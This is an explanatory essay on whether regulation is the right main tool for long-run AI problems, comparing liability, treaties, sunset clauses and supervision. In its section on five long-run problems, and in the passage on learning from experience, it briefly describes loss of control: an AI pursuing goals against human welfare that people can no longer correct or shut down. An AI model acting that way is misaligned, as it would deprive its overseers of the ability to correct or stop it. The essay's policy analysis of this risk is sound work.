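# Is regulation the wrong main tool for the long-term problems of AI?

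## What the argument claims

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of binding rules that a public authority sets in advance and enforces on identified parties, such as the company behind a chatbot or an employer who screens applicants with hiring software. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The bills covered subjects as varied as deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems, and the media called all of them "AI legislation".

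Some critics think regulation can deal with the harms AI does now, but not with the dangers they expect later, when AI systems are far more capable and companies and states compete to own them. They argue that policy should treat the two differently, and for the later dangers they would rely mainly on other tools, such as technical defences, legal liability, shared ownership or research.

The critics expect regulation to work when it requires companies that offer chatbots to protect minors, for instance by checking ages and keeping sexual material away from children. But they expect a rule to fail if it forbids companies from racing one another to superhuman AI, meaning systems that outperform people at almost every intellectual task.

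### Three claims, separately true or false

The argument makes three claims: regulation works on near-term problems, it fails on long-term structural ones, and another tool should therefore come first. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

A near-term problem is a harm that present AI systems already cause or could soon cause, and it can usually be traced to a product, a user or a company. Chatbots that harm children are an example. An inspector can open an account as a thirteen-year-old and see what the chatbot writes, and a fine falls on the company, which can fix the fault. Regulating near-term harms can still be difficult. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws were so broad that they could chill parody and satire. Researchers have also identified at least 21 mathematical definitions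 of fairness, many of them incompatible, so a regulator who demands fair hiring software must first choose a definition. The defensible claim is that rules on such harms *can* work, not that the existing ones do.

Long-run structural problems come from incentives and from shifts of power among many actors, and they grow as AI becomes more capable. Some may already be under way, since "long-run" refers to the kind of problem rather than its date. In a race, for example, the damage comes from each contender speeding up because the others do, rather than from any single product. A law in one country doesn't stop contenders elsewhere.

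The claim that regulation "fails" on such a problem can mean that it achieves nothing or does harm, or only that it cannot solve the problem alone. The same writer may hold both views. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that difficulties of verification, national self-interest and the breadth of AI's benefits will defeat any attempt to hold AI back worldwide. Yet Koonin, a former US Under Secretary for Science, would also regulate frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day) by requiring them to keep records of capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and to open those records to a government body. He thinks such rules can make domestic developers accountable but cannot control development abroad.

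The claim about priority is comparative, so it needs its own argument. A law with only a small chance of slowing a race to superhuman AI is still the best tool available if liability and public research have even smaller chances. Regulation might also work fairly well and still deserve second place, if defences do more for the same money. It is also unclear whether putting a tool first means using it earliest, giving it the largest budget or giving it the most political effort. The policy writer Leicht is concerned with political effort in *AI Is Not A Product*, where he warns that advocates have limited political capital and could use it on the wrong kind of rule.

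Curl and Rozenshtein take a milder position than the critics. They call regulation "one tool among many" and want lawmakers to consider which intervention is most likely to work for each harm. They recommend strengthening defences where possible, and they warn that an unenforceable rule may be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens only those who comply. Their advice supports the critics on only some problems.

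### Two positions that resemble it

The thesis is compatible with supporting some AI regulation, though opponents sometimes take it to mean that all AI regulation is bad, which would include the chatbot rule. Koonin describes rules on hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and policing as feasible and already under way, and says he does not contest them. Leicht expects a patchwork of product rules to stifle useful AI, but the measures he wants instead include transparency duties and rules aimed at developers.

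The claim that regulation is premature is closer to the thesis and easier to mistake for it. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser attribute this claim especially to Silicon Valley libertarians, who would wait until the problems of AI are better understood. They recall an example that gives the claim some support. The authorities of the early railways feared that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the boilers that actually exploded. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser answer that waiting is also a decision with consequences, and that lawmakers can revise a rule that turns out badly.

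The prematurity claim is about timing, so its holders could support a rule on the AI race in five years, once they know what to write in it. For critics of regulation as the main tool, more knowledge would not be enough, because those who must obey the rule would still have reasons to refuse. The reply that rules can change therefore works much better against the first group than the second, since a legislature can correct a badly drafted clause on chatbots at its next session but cannot gain authority over a foreign laboratory by redrafting.

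### What counts as regulation

The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines regulation broadly, as the diverse instruments by which governments set requirements on enterprises and citizens. It includes all laws, informal orders, and even the rules of self-regulatory bodies to which a government has delegated power. On that definition a liability statute is regulation as well, and the proposal to put liability before regulation hardly makes sense. The narrower definition (binding, set in advance, enforced by a public authority on identified parties) keeps the alternatives apart. Each of them could in principle address either example:

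| Tool | How it works | Chatbots and minors | Race to superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | An authority sets a duty in advance and enforces it | A law requires age checks before launch | A law caps the computation a company may use in training |
| Liability | Whoever causes harm pays afterwards | Parents sue after a child comes to harm | Victims sue the developer whose system did the damage |
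| Taxes and transfers | The state prices an activity or moves money | A levy falls on revenue from under-age users | A levy falls on very large training runs |
| Public spending | The state pays for protection or knowledge | The state funds research on chatbots and children | The state funds cyber defence and safety research |
| Voluntary promises | A company sets its own duty and may drop it | A company pledges to turn children away | Developers pledge to slow down together |
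| Treaties | States bind one another | States agree to pass child-protection laws | States agree to limit training and to allow inspection |

Liability is the hardest of these to separate from regulation. It takes effect after the harm, but the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful beforehand, which is why Curl and Rozenshtein treat it as a mixed case. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation serves society better: whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

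His factors give different results for the two examples. A chatbot company can probably pay for the injury of one child, and the parents know whom to sue. A developer whose system caused a catastrophe could not pay for it, and the victims of a race might struggle to say which contender was responsible. According to Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, AI harms often strain liability in this way because they tend to be systemic, occur at scale and have causes that are hard to prove, or because they are so far only risks of future harm. Ability to pay and likelihood of suit therefore tend to favour regulation in the catastrophic cases, which is awkward for a critic who would replace rules with lawsuits there. The regulator's lack of knowledge favours liability. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), neither tool reduces risk as far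 as it should, and using both is generally better than using one.

A corrective tax leaves a company free to continue as long as it pays, so Shavell lists taxation as another method of control, alongside liability and regulation. Public spending doesn't require developers to act in any particular way. Voluntary promises can look like regulation when a government organises them. In June 2026 the US president issued an executive order under which frontier developers may share models with federal evaluators, but a company that declines breaks no rule. As Koonin describes it, the order expressly rules out any reading that would make licensing mandatory.

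Treaties are the awkward case because they bind states, whereas the builders of the most capable AI are mostly companies. A treaty therefore usually reaches those companies through a domestic law that the state still has to write and enforce. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, drew up the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which works this way. Article 1 obliges each party to adopt "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". Article 3 obliges each party to address the risks that private companies create, but lets it choose between applying the convention's principles to those companies and taking other suitable steps. The Dutch Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, records that the European Union will rely on its AI Act, Norway will apply the principles,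 and Ukraine will take other measures.

The convention would do little about a race between states to build superhuman AI, because that race would fall largely within its exceptions. It leaves out national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use. By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and only the European Union had ratified it. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including three from the organisation's member states, to enter into force.

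A critic who calls for "a treaty, not regulation" may be asking for both regulation and an agreement between states. But a treaty may require no rules for companies if governments only make promises about their own conduct, such as limiting what their armies build.

### Five long-run problems

Loss of control is the danger that an advanced AI system pursues goals that conflict with human welfare and that people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Leicht points out that this could begin with a model that a developer runs only inside its own company, where rules written for products do not apply.

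Developers or states race when they fear the consequences of coming second. A company that would rather test for another six months releases its system now because a rival will not wait. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the same pressure as a reason to cut safety work that brings no market advantage.

More and more people can obtain AI able to help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the model's learned parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model, and recalling it is close to impossible. Knowledge of virology serves vaccine research as well as weapons, which makes the problem harder.

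Concentration of power is the possibility that a few companies or governments gain so much power from AI that nobody can hold them to account. This matters especially for regulation because the firms that most need oversight may be the best able to weaken it. They would do this through regulatory capture, which means bending rules or regulators towards the interests of the firms they govern.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. It can happen without an AI rebelling or people conspiring. Each step may look reasonable to the person who takes it, so a regulator would struggle to define what to forbid.

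### Where a rule applies, and what kind of problem it meets

Use rules govern how people apply AI, for example in hiring, medicine or products for children. Development rules govern the training, testing and securing of the most capable systems, before or apart from any particular use. They often apply only to models or developers above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. Koonin builds his paper on the distinction between use rules and development rules. He complains that people who speak of "regulating AI" as one project rely on the feasibility of use rules to make development rules look feasible too.

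Use rules and development rules can each address both near-term and long-run problems. The chatbot rule is a use rule for a near-term problem, and the race rule is a development rule for a long-run one. But Koonin himself favours narrow international agreements on AI-assisted design of biological and chemical weapons, which would restrict a use in order to prevent a disaster. A law could also require developers to check before release that an image model will not produce sexual images of children, which would be a development rule for a present harm.

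The distinction also exposes a gap in some arguments. Leicht gives good reasons to think that product rules miss releases rushed by competition and loss of control inside a company. Those reasons count against use rules, but they don't show that regulation fails. Leicht instead concludes that policy should turn to the developers and to who controls data, computation and models.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, draw a related distinction between proximate and structural safety problems. Proximate safety covers nearer and more tractable risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance and biased algorithms. Structural safety covers concentrated power, weakened democratic oversight and misaligned advanced systems. They studied 35 speeches, press releases and statements by African governments and the African Union, together with national AI strategies,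 and found that the governments wrote mostly about proximate risks and hardly at all about structural ones. They suggest this is partly because proximate risks have identifiable victims and fit familiar regulatory frameworks, while structural risks are diffuse and hard to turn into a concrete measure.

Iluobe and Selvan reach a weaker conclusion than the critics. They hold that domestic regulation *alone* cannot handle structural risks, and they call for international coordination and stronger institutions, which would probably mean more rules. They also repeat a caution from the AI ethics researchers Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone that labels such as "near-term" and "long-term" can conflate how capable a system is, how soon a harm will come, how certain it is and how bad it would be.

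They also warn that the two kinds of safety are connected. For example, they say widespread disinformation undermines democratic accountability and weakens oversight, which makes it easier for power to concentrate. If they are right, a law against election deepfakes also partly addresses a structural problem, even if its drafters did not intend it to. Another article in Lawfare goes further and treats many measures against present harms as first steps towards regulating advanced systems.

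The connection can also count against use rules. Leicht recalls the debate over whether smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health. If they did, no single phone or app was responsible, and a regulator who judged each product separately would have found little to forbid. The same could happen with chatbots. Each might satisfy the rule on minors while their combined presence in childhood did harm that no inspector was looking for.

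## The argument that early rules will be the wrong rules

Some critics think the first rules for any new technology tend to go wrong, because the people writing them cannot yet know what the technology will do to society. Others worry more about motives, and expect governments and large companies to shape the rules to serve their own interests.

Both objections could be too broad, since they might also imply that regulation is the wrong tool for near-term problems. A legislator who cannot foresee what AI will do to democracy may not foresee what a chatbot law will do to children either.

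### What regulators can foresee

In a 2024 essay, *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax*, the economist John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution asks when regulators or experts have ever correctly predicted the social impact of a new technology, according to the Hoover Institution's (2024) summary. He answers that nobody ever has. Sooran's *Cochrane's Law* quotes a passage in which Cochrane lists inventions from movable type and the steam engine to birth control and social media. He doubts that historians agree even now on the effects of such inventions, for instance on whether the industrial revolution helped or hindered democracy.

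Cochrane uses printing as an example in a passage that appears in Managerial Econ's *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024). Luther wrote many pamphlets that the Catholic Church regarded as misinformation, and the Church censored what it could. The censors had reason to be afraid, since the Reformation led to a century of disastrous wars. But printing also made possible the scientific journal, the Enlightenment and, arguably, democracy. Cochrane writes that nobody at the time foresaw these consequences, because people cared more about salvation.

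Other examples in the essay are about the harm caution can do. China in the early 1400s had far larger ships than Europe, but its emperors banned ocean voyages in 1430 and the Europeans moved in. European governments have all but banned genetically modified food, which Cochrane says they did without scientific evidence of harm. He also blames the regulators of the 1970s for crippling nuclear power over small radiation exposures and thereby making climate change worse.

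These examples support different conclusions. On Cochrane's account, the emperors correctly foresaw that merchants would threaten their power. The Church also judged correctly that the press endangered its authority. Both used their foresight to protect themselves, so their cases are evidence about motives. Food and nuclear power come closer to supporting the claim that early rules will be wrong, because in those cases, if he is right, regulators overrated a danger.

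Cochrane would regulate a technology only after people have gained experience with it, and he thinks there has "always been time to learn". Early airplanes, for example, were dangerous, and people made them safer as problems appeared. He doubts that a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rulebook for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel.

That was true of airplanes because society survives a crash and can study what went wrong. Learning from experience requires errors that people can recover from. If an advanced AI system permanently escaped human control, or a small group used AI to take permanent control of a state, there might be nobody able to write a better rule. Cochrane's list also contains only technologies that humanity survived, so it could not include a case in which there was no time to learn. This does not show that AI is such a case, but we cannot rule it out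 from the historical record.

He accepts regulation once people understand a problem concretely, so he has little reason to object in principle to a rule against a harm chatbots have already done to children. His objection is strongest for long-run problems, because people know least about them, but some of those are also the problems where waiting could do the most harm.

One of Cochrane's own examples is awkward for his argument. He thinks COVID-19 almost certainly came from a human-engineered virus, and concludes that governments should have regulated gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities to study them. The origin of the virus remains in dispute. But if he is right, the world learned which research to regulate from a pandemic, and a rule would have had to come before the pandemic to be useful.

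### The economists' dispute of 2026

In July 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham published a short statement calling for action on AI. It had more than 200 signatories at its release, including sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Two days later Axios (2026) put the number close to 2,000. The signatories say AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They want incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people, but they do not name any particular law.

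Cochrane replied on X that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. On a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he gave the economist's usual test for regulation, which is to document a market failure, show how a rule could fix it and consider how the rule itself might fail. He complained that the signatories had not documented a market failure.

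Cochrane would respond to job losses if and when they appear. He said that automated looms cut the wages of skilled weavers in early nineteenth-century Britain, but that the number of textile jobs rose dramatically. According to the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report* (2026), he had argued in May that policymakers should first deal with failing schools, labour regulation and occupational licensing, which already limit work and growth.

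The signatories would find Cochrane's test harder to meet than people who fear a catastrophe would. A worker who loses a job to a cheaper machine has suffered a loss, but economists would not usually call that a market failure. The failure is easy to describe when a developer risks a disaster whose victims it could never compensate, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Cochrane may still doubt that any regulator could fix it.

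Korinek, an economist on leave at the AI developer Anthropic, disputes the comparison with earlier inventions. Societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, he says, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". If AI does move that fast, though, a detailed rule will also go out of date sooner, so speed is a reason to prepare early but not to trust the first draft of a law.

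Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who signed the statement, disputes the idea that no one is steering AI now. He said on X that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work. On this view, the choice is whether companies steer AI alone or the public also has some say.

Cochrane and Acemoglu had already disagreed in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints the end of Cochrane's essay, where he quotes Acemoglu's warning that disrupting complex social relations has unforeseen consequences. Cochrane agrees, and infers that regulators can do nothing about consequences nobody foresees. That does not follow, because people often prepare for trouble they cannot predict in detail, as when a city funds a fire brigade without knowing which houses will burn.

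Ignorance about AI is also a stronger objection to some rules than to others. A commenter in the forum thread *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* agrees that government regulation of AI will probably go badly, and therefore favours an international pause on development, which would demand less technical competence. A pause does require fewer judgements about how AI works, but it would do far more harm than a reporting duty if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

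### The Collingridge dilemma

Both Cochrane and Korinek could be right. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change its course easily but know too little about its harms. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited a British royal commission that thought dust from untarred roads was the worst problem of the early motor car.

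The Collingridge dilemma also applies to near-term harms. A legislature that waits for good evidence about companion chatbots may find that millions of people have come to depend on them. Both halves of the dilemma are worse for long-run problems, because the effects are harder to foresee and late control, which is expensive for other technologies, might be impossible. The release of an open-weight model is a small example, since the developer can delay it indefinitely but can hardly undo it.

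Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than simply to wait. This advice is difficult to apply to AI because both the technology and the law can become hard to change. People who fear bad statutes want to keep the law flexible, while those who fear the technology want to keep its development reversible. Which matters more depends on whether an unwise law or an unwise release would be harder to undo.

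### Leaving the law to judges

In *Law Proofing the Future*, an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, Dickinson (2026) regards legislation as the greater danger. He would rely mainly on the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case, such as the duty to take reasonable care. These rules mention no particular technology, so they need not go out of date when technology changes. He argues that new statutes tend to follow a wave of public fear, and that agencies then find their detailed rules too cumbersome to update. He wants legal change to be rare, modest and general.

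Elevators are one of his main examples. In 1854 Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake by standing on a raised platform while an assistant cut the rope. Courts later judged elevator accidents largely under the ordinary duty of care, while legislatures passed special laws, some of them odd. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute, a little over two miles an hour. New York did not let women operate elevators before seven in the morning. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

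The history is less one-sided than Dickinson's summary of it. In his footnotes, he mentions statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors, which sound like good rules. He also cites an 1895 case in which a Wisconsin court threw out a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with it. Courts later abandoned that restriction, but the change did little for people injured in the meantime.

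Dickinson thinks the common law can absorb AI in the same way. When ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, some people wondered whether a machine could defame anyone. Dickinson answers that defamation never required a human author, and that a company is liable if it carelessly designed the system that published the falsehood or left the falsehood up after learning of it. If nobody can trace a self-driving car's error to a particular fault, he thinks judges can presume carelessness or stop requiring proof of it.

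Courts, however, act after someone has suffered harm and can name a defendant. That is tolerable for libel and elevator accidents, but it does little to prevent an irreversible disaster, because the threat of damages is a weak deterrent when no developer could pay them. Gradual disempowerment might never produce a lawsuit, because it could happen without any single step wronging anyone.

Dickinson's AI cases mostly involve libel, vehicle accidents and deceptive website design, all near-term harms. His argument is therefore strongest where critics of long-run regulation concede that regulation works. Anyone he persuades would also have to doubt new chatbot statutes.

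### Rules that expire

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, leave more room for legislation. They worry that statutes are "sticky", because companies build business models and compliance departments around a new law and then have reasons to keep it even if it works badly. Mistakes in a large market's rules can also spread. California's flammability standard for furniture in effect became national, and manufacturers across the country added flame retardants that may be toxic. Dickinson and Frazier make a similar complaint about compute thresholds, which they expect many more models to cross than legislators intended.

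They propose three devices for legislators who insist on legislating:

- A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it on the evidence.
- A *sunrise clause* delays a rule until stated conditions hold, for example until the agency employs people who can evaluate what developers submit.
- *Retrospective review* means that the statute itself names who will check its results, by what measures, and which findings will lead to revision or repeal.

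Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will adopt any of this, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. They would therefore fall back on the common law. They answer the complaint that courts are slow by arguing that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in mistakes.

A sunset clause suits an age-check rule for chatbots well, because after three years a legislature could ask how many children still got through and how many adults the checks turned away. It works less well for a rule against losing control of AI systems. If that rule were due to expire after five years without a catastrophe, the legislature could hardly tell whether the rule had worked or had never been needed. Evidence to settle that question seldom exists for rare disasters, so a useful rule may lapse by default.

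Sunrise clauses carry a related risk, because the rule never takes effect if the legislature never funds the evaluators. Dickinson and Frazier do accept targeted, temporary statutes where novel, systemic risks emerge, which puts them closer to cautious supporters of regulation than their title suggests.

### What governments and companies want

More knowledge would not help much if governments had little wish to use it well. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes on economics and technology, argues in his 2024 essay *AI Regulation Is Unsafe* that governments have weak incentives to care about long-term, global costs and strong incentives to push AI forward for their own purposes. A government that fears a rival's army, for instance, has a reason to want powerful AI sooner. If it is also competing to build that AI, passing a law to slow the race would go against what it sees as its own interest.

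This objection is more specific to long-run problems than Cochrane's is. The parents of a child harmed by a chatbot can vote in the next election, but people in other countries and people not yet born cannot. A government can therefore be quite good at regulating chatbots for minors and still do a poor job of protecting against a global catastrophe.

Tabarrok also claimed that no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. That claim has held up poorly. California's legislators debated SB 1047 in the same year, and Curl and Rozenshtein describe state bills from 2025, some of which addressed rogue AI systems. Dickinson and Frazier describe both SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act as attempts to restrict the development and deployment of advanced models. The legal news service Mondaq reported in April 2026 that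 New York had finalised the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Tabarrok's claim about incentives could still be right despite this correction, because a government may take up a subject without making serious sacrifices for it. The presidential order of June 2026 left frontier developers free to decline federal evaluation, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. Tabarrok would have predicted both, but ordinary legislative caution could also explain them.

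Companies also have reasons to want regulation. The usual account of regulatory capture goes back to economists Dickinson cites, including George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A rule that shields a few large firms is worth a great deal to each of them but costs each member of the public only a little, so the firms lobby harder.

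Cochrane thinks AI developers have an especially strong reason to seek such a rule. They spend enormous sums on a model that is cheap to run and soon obsolete, and a newcomer who builds on their ideas could take the profits. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) report in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* that the number of organisations lobbying on AI in the United States rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. They also note that several companies that supported licensing might profit from it. That is a reason to examine licensing proposals closely, but a rule that a company favours can also be good for the public.

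Large firms can benefit from a rule even without regulatory capture. Mississippi requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Dickinson reports that Bluesky, a small competitor of the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and that Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Age checks for chatbots might create the same problem for small AI companies, so this objection applies to near-term rules as well.

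A captured rule on hiring software may waste money and leave job applicants unprotected, but one on frontier models could increase the power of the companies it was meant to restrain, and concentrated power is itself one of the long-run problems. However, legislators can write rules on AI development to cover only the largest developers, which is harder with a rule meant to protect every child from every chatbot.

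### How a safety rule could reduce safety

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes several such failures in short fictional scenes. Its author presents them as patterns rather than predictions, but expects more than one of them to occur if governments regulate AI heavily.

In one scene, Alice works on the safety team of an AI company and suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored. The safety agency will not approve the model because the model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos, heavy piercings or partly shaved heads. The agency's rules predate an important technical advance, and everyone knows they are out of date. Alice's manager orders her to drop her own investigation and work only on the agency's complaint, or lose her job. Because of the rules, the company's scarce safety staff must work on a problem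 they consider minor instead of a danger that might matter greatly.

The mechanism is plausible wherever a company has few safety researchers and treats compliance as their job. It is less clear that Alice would do better without the agency. Her manager has already given her two months and a colleague's help, she has found nothing, and her manager's boss is losing patience. With no approval to wait for, the company might have launched the model. The rule that gets in her way concerns a near-term harm, so if the scene is realistic, critics who welcome near-term rules must consider how those rules affect long-run safety work inside the same companies.

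In another scene, a small group wants computing power for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. The agency refuses, though it readily approves large training runs by leading AI companies and military contractors. Its forms suit such organisations, and officials regard them as national assets. One character remarks that nobody should expect an agency to pursue a goal just because its founders created it to do so. The author draws a parallel with US environmental law, which has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable projects. Tabarrok's argument applies here too, since the agency restrains safety research and lets the race continue.

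In a third scene, a law forbids anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computation without a licence. The law ends useful open-weight models, and everyone must buy AI from a few companies, three of which come to produce more than half of all manufactured goods in the United States. The law might keep dangerous models out of careless hands, as intended, but only by concentrating power further. The author grants that open models have disadvantages too. A legislator therefore has to compare the two dangers, and cannot learn from a story how likely either is.

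### Four common proposals

Guha and colleagues, a mostly Stanford-based group of lawyers and computer scientists, examine four proposals, asking whether complying with each would reduce the harm in question and whether anyone could comply with it or enforce it. They accept a role for government but warn that a hurried rule may miss its target or damage some other public goal.

All four require legislators to say which AI systems a rule covers and which updates turn an old system into a new one. They also require government to have technical staff, but fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs were entering government at the time.

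*Disclosure* rules make developers publish information about, for example, a system's performance and training data. Unless somebody decides what to measure and can judge the answers, developers produce documents that look like oversight but nobody learns much from them. Disclosure can also conflict with privacy. A public report on whether a system treats ethnic groups equally requires data about ethnicity, which privacy rules may discourage anyone from collecting.

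*Registration* gives the information to a regulator, sometimes with a ban on unregistered models. It depends heavily on the definition of a covered model. If the definition uses a computation threshold, a developer could train several models below it and combine their outputs, and a small but dangerous model would never appear on the register.

*Licensing* requires approval before a company develops or releases a system. It needs an agency, criteria for applicants and agreed tests, which Guha and colleagues expect to take months or years to establish. At worst it would burden small organisations, impede useful safety research and leave the market to a handful of rich companies. They also note that occupational licensing in other trades can raise prices without necessarily improving quality. Cochrane argued on the Cato podcast that chatbots are a means of communication, so he expects officials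 with a veto to ask first about disputed elections or other political subjects. His worry is serious for a licence that covers what a model may output, but weaker for one that only tests whether it can help build weapons.

*Audits* need clear standards and auditors who do not depend on the company they examine. Guha and colleagues fear that auditors who depend on the company and can interpret the standards loosely would approve almost anything. They recommend government oversight of auditors, modeled on the US board that supervises the auditors of public companies.

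The analysis dates from 2023, and governments may since have gained some of the expertise it found they lacked. Most of the difficulties would also arise for near-term rules. An auditor of hiring software needs a standard of fairness, just as an auditor of a frontier model needs a standard of danger. The frontier case is harder mainly because people can check claims about hiring against actual decisions but have no record of catastrophes to check a danger test against.

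Guha and colleagues would sometimes regulate something other than AI. If the fear is that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, they suggest that tighter rules for the laboratories that provide the infrastructure may reduce some of the danger more readily than rules for AI. This would still be regulation against a long-term problem, but legislators would not have to predict which model is dangerous.

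They also want companies to report harmful or alarming behaviour by AI systems, such as generating biological pathogens, so that government can learn before it writes more detailed rules. Cochrane's advice to regulate from experience would be safer with such reporting, because regulators could also learn from near misses. Reporting would help with loss of control if dangerous systems gave warning signs and developers noticed and disclosed them. Gradual disempowerment would be harder to catch, since a company that replaces some of its staff with a well-functioning AI system has no incident to report.

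## The argument that later problems lie beyond a regulator's control

A regulator might understand a danger and want to prevent it, but lack the power. Koonin thinks governments are in this position with AI development, because many of the people they would need to restrain are in other countries or could move there. The theory of gradual disempowerment raises a more basic worry. Regulators get their authority from the state, and AI could remove many of the reasons states have to serve their citizens.

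### Koonin's three constraints

Koonin is doubtful about rules on AI development because dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions work on capable AI, using published methods and commercially available chips. He sees verification, national self-interest and the breadth of AI's benefits as the constraints on such rules.

Koonin explains verification by comparing AI with weapons. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants and reactors, which satellites can see, and its tests shake the ground and leave traces in the air. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore has buildings to inspect and material to count. Iraq, North Korea and Libya evaded it for a time, but he still counts the system as a partial success. Biological weapons are harder to detect because a laboratory can be small. Even so, companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and a state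 preparing an attack might first vaccinate its own people, which others could notice.

Koonin thinks AI development gives inspectors nothing comparable. Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, and training is hard to detect. In his example, an outsider could not tell whether a rented cluster was training a language model with 70 billion parameters or forecasting the weather. This example makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, since the largest training runs need far more chips and electricity than a model of that size and may be easier to find. He adds that AI makes biological weapons harder to control, because it could help someone design a pathogen that the screening databases do not recognise.

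Even with perfect inspection, states would have to want to comply. Koonin expects them to sign agreements and then break them once compliance becomes expensive, as he thinks they did after the climate agreements of Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris. The costs of cutting emissions fall immediately on particular industries, while the benefits come later and go to everyone, including countries that did nothing. AI also brings military advantages, so a state that kept its promise while a rival cheated would risk its security as well as its income. The temptation to cheat would grow as armies relied more on AI.

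Koonin also expects an agreement to restrain the states that worry him least and leave their rivals free. Outsiders can check compliance in a democracy with open research and independent courts, but not in a secretive authoritarian state.

Game theorists call this a social dilemma. Each party does better by going ahead, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all held back. In the preliminary paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) finds this structure in AI development and notes that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation only if the parties are patient and can observe one another. Poor verification therefore makes the problem of self-interest worse.

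Koonin's remaining constraint is domestic politics. Most countries could give up nuclear weapons without losing anything their citizens used. Holding back AI could mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, so oncologists, farmers, programmers and teachers would oppose restraint. He doubts that any government could resist them indefinitely. Public hostility to AI does not change his mind, because he thinks that Americans who complain about AI mostly object to its energy needs or to its use in hiring, policing and the media, and that few object to the United States leading in its development.

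These are serious obstacles to a worldwide limit on AI, but Koonin holds broad agreements to a stricter standard than narrow ones. He describes the Chemical Weapons Convention as "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing", and would copy it for a few uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons. A broad agreement that some states violated might also be better than nothing if it slowed the race. His best answer is that governments lose little by giving up chemical weapons, because these have few peaceful uses. In that case, his argument depends more on the breadth of AI's benefits than on the history of cheating, which is common to both kinds of agreement. The historian Niall Ferguson, in another paper for the Hoover Institution, also draws on arms control but is much more hopeful. According to Koonin's summary, Ferguson wants a rapid détente between the United States and China,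 built on limits to AI weapons.

Two of Koonin's claims are also in tension. He says a bedroom can now be a laboratory, but thinks it matters enormously which companies are at the frontier. It would matter less who was ahead if almost anyone could build dangerous AI. If the leaders matter because they can do things nobody else can do yet, a government with authority over those few companies has some control over the most dangerous systems, at least until others catch up.

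### Why AI companies are not banks

Koonin doubts that a safety test before release would work well, because people use one model for so many purposes and the technology changes so quickly. He has more respect for a proposal to supervise frontier developers as governments supervise banks. Rather than approving products one at a time, a bank examiner stays in regular contact with the bank, reads its confidential records and can demand changes before a problem becomes a public crisis.

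Koonin objects that examiners have leverage over banks that they would lack over AI companies. A bank must accept supervision to get the charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank that it needs, while an AI developer needs none of these. If a developer found supervision intolerable, he writes, it could relocate, distribute its work or publish its models openly. An American examiner would also have no authority over the thousands of people developing capable systems elsewhere.

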